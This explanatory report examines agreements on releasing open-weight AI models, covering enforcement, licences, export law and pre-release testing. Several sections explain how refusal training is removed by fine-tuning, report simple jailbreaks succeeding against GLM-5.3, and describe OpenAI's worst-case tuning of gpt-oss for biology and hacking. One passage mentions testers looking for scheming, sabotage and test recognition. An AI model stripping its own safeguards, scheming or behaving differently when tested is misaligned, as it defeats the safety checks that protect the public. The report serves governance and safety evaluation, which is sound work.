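# Agreements on Releasing Open-Weight AI Models: Commitments Made Before Release

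## What changes when model weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. An agreement on releasing such a model is a promise about when, and on what conditions, the developer will publish the weights. These promises mostly concern the time before publication, because afterward the developer has very little control over the model left to bargain with.

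### Weights, safeguards and hosted access

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and predicts the text that comes next. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them, example by example, until the predictions are good. A large model's training examples contain trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), according to a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The computing needed for training is also expensive, but anyone who copies the finished file gets the model without paying for that computing.

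Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as text in a language missing from the original data. It takes far less computing power and skill than training from scratch. Developers also fine-tune their own models before launch, for purposes including refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

Refusal training is a safeguard inside the weights. Other safeguards are outside them: input and output filters, monitoring for misuse, identity checks, and bans. These work only if requests pass through the provider's machines, as they do under hosted access, where the provider keeps the weights and people use the model through the provider's website or programming interface.

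Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a range from systems reserved for a company's own staff, through hosted access, to releases in which weights, data and code are all freely available. In between, a developer may give the weights only to vetted researchers or may open access in stages. The most important boundary is whether the public can download the weights. A developer that does not allow this is withholding the weights, even if it sells hosted access to millions of people.

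Models past that boundary still differ in how open they are. "Open source" properly implies much more than downloadable weights. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its data and code. To run or change the model, however, they mainly need its weights.

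### What the developer gives up

Once weights are published, people can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it. A provider that hosts a model can monitor its traffic, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can also authenticate users, limit the rate of their requests and block them at any time. Without that access, the developer loses the chance to stop a particular misuse, as well as records that would have helped it judge whether publishing was a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that sound cost-benefit analysis is hindered by the difficulty of tracking where open models go and what people do with them.

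A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to cut off users, along with the ability to see what they do with the model. A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the violator and have some leverage over them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. Licence terms probably work better on established companies, which have customers and legal departments and so have much more reason to comply than an anonymous downloader. According to TechInformed, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI requires qualifying businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement, and requires large products that use the model to carry Moonshot's branding.

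Faults also become harder to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a better one and ask people to switch.

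The developer also cannot take the model back. It can delete the weights from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, but NTIA observes that people who already have them can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off.

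Large models need expensive hardware, which puts some limit on these changes. NTIA suggests that legal measures such as takedown requests have more effect on models run in commercial data centres. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight high-end Nvidia H100 chips even when compressed to one byte per parameter. The chips alone cost upwards of $200,000. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, its weights alone would fill 35 such chips. Few people own that much hardware, and governments can impose legal requirements on the cloud companies that rent it out. Smaller models are harder to control this way. GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, so a machine big enough for Llama 3.1 405B should hold it comfortably. A criminal group of moderate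 means could buy or rent such a machine.

### Why refusals come off cheaply

When someone else runs a model, its developer can no longer enforce the safeguards around it. The developer can publish its filters with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worth doing, but users can leave them out.

Published weights retain the effects of refusal training, but because fine-tuning produced those effects, more fine-tuning can remove them. A user can train the model on examples in which it answers requests it would otherwise decline. A common method called low-rank adaptation reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. For example, if one layer of the model contains a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, or 64 million numbers, the correction could be the product of an 8,000 by 16 grid and a 16 by 8,000 grid, which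 together contain 256,000 numbers. Training then has to adjust only 0.4 per cent as many numbers as the full grid contains.

A model's knowledge is much harder to change than its behavior. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training, and that removing it afterwards is difficult. An attacker can therefore remove a model's refusals while keeping the knowledge that could help them. Thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. Özcan and colleagues report that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change.

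Developers can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model has less of it to reveal if its safeguards are removed. Some teams have greatly reduced the information a model holds about biological weapons risks in this way, but a trial of filtering on gpt-oss had no useful effect. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that tamper-resistance can at most make this laborious.

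The safeguards on recent open-weight models have been easy to bypass. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got round this by asking again a few times. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at the American developer Anthropic reported on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison because it sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and had much the same experience with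 other open models.

### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

In late 2026, Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish the strongest open-weight models. Amazon became a serious American entrant on December 1, when it released the weights of its Ergo model. Closed models still lead, and they held the top four places in the general ranking that Mozilla reproduced in September, followed by four open models.

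The gap between open and closed models is usually expressed as the time since a closed model first did as well. For hacking ability, AISI put it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested through most of 2025. The lower end of the newer range comes from 70 short tasks that each call for a particular skill. On these, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months before. The upper end comes from simulated networks in which the models had to carry out a whole attack unaided. In one of these, a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. It also says the true lag may be slightly shorter because it made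 no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

Newer figures from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. This does not show that the gap has widened again, because the index differs from AISI's tests and the starting point of the count may differ too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the finding in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 and counted back from that date, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available, whereas AISI counts from one model's release to the other's.

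*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability and shows how much the starting point matters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed and no open model had overtaken it. Amazon's Ergo was already 175 days behind at release. Raschka's longer series also gives some reason to doubt the common claim that open models are steadily catching up. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and most large releases since then have been two to six months behind. On Epoch AI's own general index, the average lag since January 2026 is four months. The narrowing that AISI found may be real for hacking but not for every ability.

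All these estimates compare publicly available models. Closed developers may reach a given score earlier with models they haven't released, as Raschka notes, so the gap between open models and the best existing models is probably larger. The public gap is still the useful one for defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time, when those with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

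### What withholding costs

People want open weights for many of the same properties that make them hard to control. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Its copy stays the same, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it without notice or retire it. Users can also adapt the model freely and study its internals, which some safety research requires. AISI's transparency team depends partly on open weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

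Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. At list prices, one long run through AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The wider economic gain is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues looked for studies of it but had to argue by analogy from open-source software.

Mozilla's favourite examples are a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released everything. These make a good case for open weights in general, but they are less relevant to agreements about dangerous capabilities, since developers are unlikely to withhold a model small enough to run on a farmer's phone. Withholding would hurt people who want to run near-frontier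 models on their own machines, including security teams.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also reports a reply from Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, who calls this claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than their targets. For example, a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

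## Why the moment before release is where an agreement can bind

The argument for building an agreement around the decision to publish is about enforcement. A duty is enforceable when others can see a breach, attribute it to someone the agreement binds, and stop or remedy it. If any of these conditions is missing, compliance depends on the developer's willingness.

Suppose a developer promises that nobody will use its published model to write malware. A breach would happen on a private machine, out of sight. If it were discovered, the person responsible would usually be a stranger who had signed nothing and whom the developer could not stop. If the developer instead promises to give an evaluator the finished model a month before publication, the evaluator knows on the due date whether it has arrived and, if not, who failed to send it. The evaluator can then object before the weights are published.

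### Seven duties put to the test

The table applies these conditions to duties that an agreement on an open-weight model might contain.

| Duty | When it falls | Can others see a breach? | Can they attribute it? | Can they stop or remedy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Before release | Only by inspecting the data or testing for the missing knowledge | Yes, to the developer | Yes, until release, by retraining or withholding |
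| Keep the weights secure | Before release | Inspectors can check precautions, but a theft may go unnoticed | Poor precautions, yes; a theft, often not | The developer can improve security but cannot recover a stolen copy |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Before release | Yes, if results are due by a fixed date | Yes | Yes, by delaying release |
| Withhold the weights | At release | Yes, because publication is public | Usually, though a developer could pass off a leak as theft | Only before the weights are out |
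| Monitor use | After release | Only on services that host the model | Hosts, yes; private users, rarely | Only on those services |
| Respond to incidents | After release | Partly: others can see whether the developer reports and issues a fix | Yes | Partly: users can ignore the fix |
| Recall the weights | After release | Yes, but nobody can perform the duty | No one party holds all the copies | No |

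Publication is a highly visible breach of the duty to withhold, but by the time anyone sees it the weights are out. A bare promise not to publish therefore meets the first two conditions but not the third. To make the promise enforceable, the agreement has to require something visible earlier, such as notice of a planned release or delivery of the model for testing, so that the other parties have time to act.

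*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a useful source on the duties after release, partly because one of the two organisations behind it is Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The other, Concordia AI, works on AI safety and governance. Tse and colleagues looked for measures that still work once a developer has lost the safeguards around a hosted model. The developer can look for indirect signs of misuse, for example by watching for abuse of similar hosted models or scanning modified versions that people post publicly. Tse and colleagues accept that these techniques miss much of the misuse.

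Incident response commitments are a little easier to enforce after release. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, including open ones, to track and report serious incidents. A regulator can check whether a known incident was reported, but it can't make thousands of people install the repaired version.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly an outside party can stop the use of a model whose weights stay with the developer. On June 9, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

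According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, had a script greeting Fable about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

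Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

Anthropic had not broken an agreement. The two sides also disagreed about what the Amazon report showed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or pull the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws that weaker models could also find. The order worked even though this dispute was unresolved, because the government knew which company controlled the models and that company could turn them off.

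Hosted access also let the two sides reverse the decision in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier catches it over 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, Axios reported, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day, and every user got the new safeguard without installing anything.

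The legal basis was much weaker than the technical one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or source code. US export rules have generally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but it covered foreign nationals from every country. Rozenshtein finds the government's case at least plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. If a developer has agreed in advance to suspend a model under stated conditions, the other party has a firmer basis for requesting a suspension.

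### Why the same order could not recall published weights

Kimi K3's release gives some idea of how widely Fable's weights would have spread if Anthropic had published them at launch, three days before the letter came. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, and the same day Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to competing hosts. On July 28, the cloud company Hyperstack had its own copy answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software.

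If the June letter had concerned a model that had spread like this, it would have closed Anthropic's own service and perhaps its download page. Commerce could also have written to American hosts, but it would have had far less power over hosts abroad, and it could not have written to private holders it couldn't identify. Anthropic could not have put its new classifier in front of the copies that any of these hosts or private holders had.

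Publication also changes the legal position, because the export regulations don't cover software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting it on a public website is enough. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have invoked this exception, but it fits published weights much better than a hosted model whose weights outsiders could not download. When the Biden administration wrote export controls for model weights in January 2025, it applied them only to closed models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. The Trump administration later rescinded that rule.

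Before publication, model weights are the cleanest fit for export control, according to Rozenshtein, because they are the technology itself. A developer can put them entirely outside export law by posting the file.

Regulators could narrow the exception. They have already done so for files that let a machine produce a gun, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online. A similar rule for dangerous weights would give the government grounds to act against people who post or export them, but it would not delete existing copies.

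### What filtering the training data can enforce

Filtering the training data has an advantage over the other controls on an open-weight model because it changes the model file itself. It therefore affects every user, including one who downloads the model anonymously and ignores every rule. Tse and colleagues argue that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

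The argument is most convincing for biology. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge in that field consists of particular protocols, reagents and experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents. A model trained without those documents may lack the knowledge. But a user can supply a missing document in the prompt or connect the model to a search tool, and a model that reasons well enough may work out some of what its developer removed. Thinking Machines still calls the approach an open research question. It publishes open weights and would benefit if filtering worked, so its caution deserves some weight. The failed trial on gpt-oss and the overlap between attack and defence in hacking are further reasons not to rely on filtering alone.

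A promise to filter training data is also hard to verify, because the weights don't come with a readable list of what went into them. An outside party has to inspect that data, which developers rarely disclose, or test the finished model for the knowledge that should be absent. If the test finds that knowledge, the remedy is to retrain the model or withhold the weights. Such a promise can therefore bind a developer before release, but enforcing it depends on someone being able to delay the release.

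### What licences and hosts can enforce

A licence applies after release, but it mainly restricts established companies. The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* on Hugging Face lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice and obey the law. Only companies that sell access to language models and have group revenue above $20 million over any 12 months need a separate agreement. A branding rule covers products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

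Those conditions give Moonshot considerable commercial leverage. The blog Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore negotiate with nearly all the large hosts, and it could ask them to check customers' identities, keep filters running or cut off abusers. Hosts already pass some conditions down to their customers. Databricks, for instance, forbids customers from using Kimi models to build competing AI systems. That term protects Moonshot's business, but hosts could pass down safety terms in the same way.

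The licence does little about private misuse. Its two commercial conditions exempt internal use, meaning any use that doesn't make the model or its outputs available to others. A criminal gang running K3 for its own attacks could therefore be exempt from both the requirement to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot and the requirement to display a logo. The gang would breach the licence's general requirement to obey the law, but it would presumably be breaking the law already. The licence has no clause for terminating a user's rights or recalling the weights. Enforcement is up to Moonshot, so another government or company that wanted safety terms in the licence would need Moonshot to agree to include them and then to enforce them.

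Control over hosts is stronger than control over licensees in general because a host can see and refuse requests. It can do to its own customers what Anthropic did to everyone in June. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main means of control left after release. Platforms such as Hugging Face can also take down versions with their safeguards removed, though restrictions on the original often disappear when users upload modified copies. These measures work against people who need someone else to run or supply the model, but not against someone who already has the file and enough chips.

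### How many chips are enough

Someone who wants K3 for their own purposes can run it on far fewer accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, than Moonshot recommends. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more in a closely connected system. The recommendation is that high because a large cluster serves many users at a lower cost for each.

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in four bits each, so the published file is 1.56 terabytes. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the file barely fits in one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Eight AMD MI355X chips are also enough. With Nvidia's slightly older B200, the minimum is 16 chips.

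Chips from the generation before that are adequate too. On the discussion page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, one user reported running the model on 16 H200s in two machines. It produced about 17 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, a second for a single request. That is slower than the 118 tokens a second that vLLM obtained from 16 newer chips, but still faster than most people read. With 54 requests running at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second.

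Running K3 privately takes 8 to 16 high-end chips, which most individuals and probably many small criminal groups can neither buy nor rent. A government could strengthen this barrier by making cloud companies identify customers who rent that many chips, although many of those customers would be ordinary businesses. The barrier would barely affect states and wealthy companies. It also weakens as chips improve, and it was never very strong for smaller models such as GLM-5.3.

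### Whether release is the only enforceable point

An agreement can bind most strongly just before release, because release is the last point at which one identifiable party can decide for everybody. Outsiders can enforce testing and security duties earlier, and hosts can keep refusing customers long after publication. But each later control misses someone, usually the capable private user who is most worth stopping. Earlier duties such as filtering and testing get much of their force from the possibility that a developer who neglects them will not be allowed to publish.

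Even a perfectly enforced promise to withhold a model affects some people more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by assuming that each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate λ. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is also the share of the group's potential gain that withholding still prevents. At Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, withholding would still deny the model's capability to 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders after one year. Opportunistic attackers, who have little chance of stealing a model or building their own, would lose almost all of the gain from a release.

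The rates are assumptions, and different ones would change the comparison between attackers and defenders. The result for opportunists depends only on their having few alternatives, which seems a fairly safe assumption. Withholding is therefore most useful against the many people who would misuse a model they could download for free but wouldn't go to much trouble to get it. Commey also assumes that the laboratory can commit to a release policy and keep to it. In practice, an agreement has to secure that commitment while the laboratory still has the only copy.

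## Testing a model before its weights are released

Evaluators test a model before release to estimate what someone could do by misusing its weights. People need this estimate to decide whether the developer should withhold the weights. For an open-weight model, evaluators also have to consider the versions that users will make after the release.

### Why testing the shipped model is not enough

Developers of open-weight models have commonly estimated harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that such figures describe only the version the developer releases. Human experts score about 20 per cent on one of their tests, a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, tested before its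 release, scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

The shipped version's score on a dangerous task is a lower bound on the capability that matters for misuse. A misuser can use the shipped version or any other version they are able to make, and will have the capability of whichever scores highest. That score can never be lower than the shipped version's and may be far higher.

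In worst-case testing, evaluators build and test several modified versions of the model, rather than only the version to be shipped, and take the best score. If the evaluators are less skilled or less patient than the misusers, that score is still a lower bound on what misusers could achieve, though a closer one. If the evaluators have more money and better methods, they may overestimate it, which is the safer mistake. Tse and colleagues therefore use simulated tampering to get a tighter upper estimate. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and one without them widens as models get larger.

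No test before release can permanently settle what a misuser could do with a model, because fine-tuning methods and the software around models keep improving even though the published weights stay the same. Someone misusing the model in 2028 may get more out of it than the best evaluators could in 2026.

### Who receives the model, and with what access

Evaluators' access to a model determines which versions of it they can build. With hosted access, they can send requests and read the answers, and the provider may agree to switch off its filters. UK AISI calls this kind of testing useful but notes that auditors cannot use it to assess the risks of modifying a model, which requires access to the model itself.

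Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate option in which the evaluator supplies the training examples and the developer trains the model on its own machines, without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that demonstrated tampering this way. Thinking Machines offers its customers such a service, called Tinker. An outside evaluator could use a similar service to try harmful fine-tuning with much less risk that the weights are stolen, although the developer might see the evaluator's training data.

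The developer always has full access to the model, so it usually runs the most demanding tests. It also has the most to lose from a bad result.

Evaluators also need the file that the developer will release. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss that it considered similar in ability to the released one. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or manner of release. An agreement could also record a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so that anyone could check whether the developer released the same file.

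### How OpenAI built a worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. On July 11, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests and gave no new date (Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks late, with an unusually full account of its tests.

The researchers first described the misuser they had in mind as a person or group that had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

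OpenAI then removed the model's safeguards. Evaluators can test a model without the filters around it, as DeepSeek has done in its own tests, but removing refusals takes further training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions.

The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while it worked and gave it a mixture of public and private biology data. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks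 into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites containing solutions.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement, the remaining risk category in its safety policy, because it judged the model far from that category's threshold and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

### What the gpt-oss tests found

The table shows how the fine-tuned model did in biology. OpenAI compared the model with o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

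| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure laboratory know-how | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
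| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Significantly higher |

The extra training made hardly any difference to the model's hacking ability. The fine-tuned model's small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching a private copy of code for weaknesses, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

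Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other people can build software to compensate for such weaknesses, so this is only partly reassuring. OpenAI used fairly basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better when software kept track of progress and divided an attack among several agents. They say their results may also be too low because their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and because they did not try putting back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

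### Choosing the reference models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 and with other open-weight models for different purposes. It had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, the level at which its policy treats a model as a serious new danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short. OpenAI used the open-weight models to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the risk from models people can already download.

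OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune every competing model. It therefore compared a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately fine-tuned to be more dangerous with rivals it had not fine-tuned, although it did use tricks to get past the rivals' refusals. This comparison exaggerates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to the rivals, so a finding that one of them matches it is conservative.

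The comparison also changed during the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528. Competitors then released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which made it easier for OpenAI to justify releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI added both models to its own comparisons and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

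Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this standard a moving target. They add that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could push open models to a high level of risk even if no single release causes a clear jump in risk.

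### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, to review its method. METR (2025) worked from an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had gone through similar harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that were about better testing, were relevant to catastrophic risk and would take at most 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

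The review still improved the tests. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. METR marked six of its own recommendations as highly urgent and judged that OpenAI carried out five of them. For example, OpenAI corrected a protocol test that had overestimated what models could do, and it added more protocol mistakes to the harmful training data.

The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were. An outsider could therefore check how OpenAI ran the tests but not whether the results should have stopped the release.

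METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a passage about differences between the draft study and the published one, though it says its conclusions did not change. Özcan and colleagues say the release decision had no external oversight. That is a fair description of the decision, which none of the reviewers could have blocked, but it understates the review of the method.

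### Inkling's four outside testers

Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's example in 2026 with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, but gave outsiders more of the testing. Four organisations received early access:

- FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the models recognised tests.
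- Scale AI tried to make the models break the company's general rules on misuse.
- Handshake AI examined how they treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders.

The company's internal tests overlapped with some of this work and also covered harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a similar-looking harmless prompt. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where the tests concerned safeguards, it reports that they found no meaningful weakness compared with those models.

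To test the worst case, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. On weapons and hacking tasks, these versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. As Thinking Machines describes it, the exercise resembles OpenAI's removal of refusals but lacks the specialist training in biology and hacking that OpenAI then added. It gives a fair idea of what an ordinary person could do with a downloaded copy whose refusals had been removed, but is much weaker evidence about what a well-funded team could build.

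Thinking Machines' account contains no scores, so readers must either trust the comparisons or test the published weights themselves. The four testers could have warned of a danger, but the company had not said publicly which results would oblige it to withhold the weights. It plans to say in a later framework what evidence should stop a release.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, after a week of testing, the British institute AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint report on the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Others then had four days to react before the weights were due.

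The institutes tested K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a public set of real flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Some exploits only crash the browser, while the most serious let an attacker run any code they like. K3 never built one of the most serious kind, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. When partial progress was counted, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent.

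UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on the 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network that AISI had used on GLM-5.2. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Real networks would be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and its designers had made sure there was a path through it.

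K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had to disable the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability.

They called the assessment preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their usual tests and based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also reported no harmful fine-tuning. Removing K3's refusals would probably have changed little, since refusals had not interfered with the tests, but specialist training or better software might have raised its scores. The published figures are therefore a lower bound on what someone with the weights could do.

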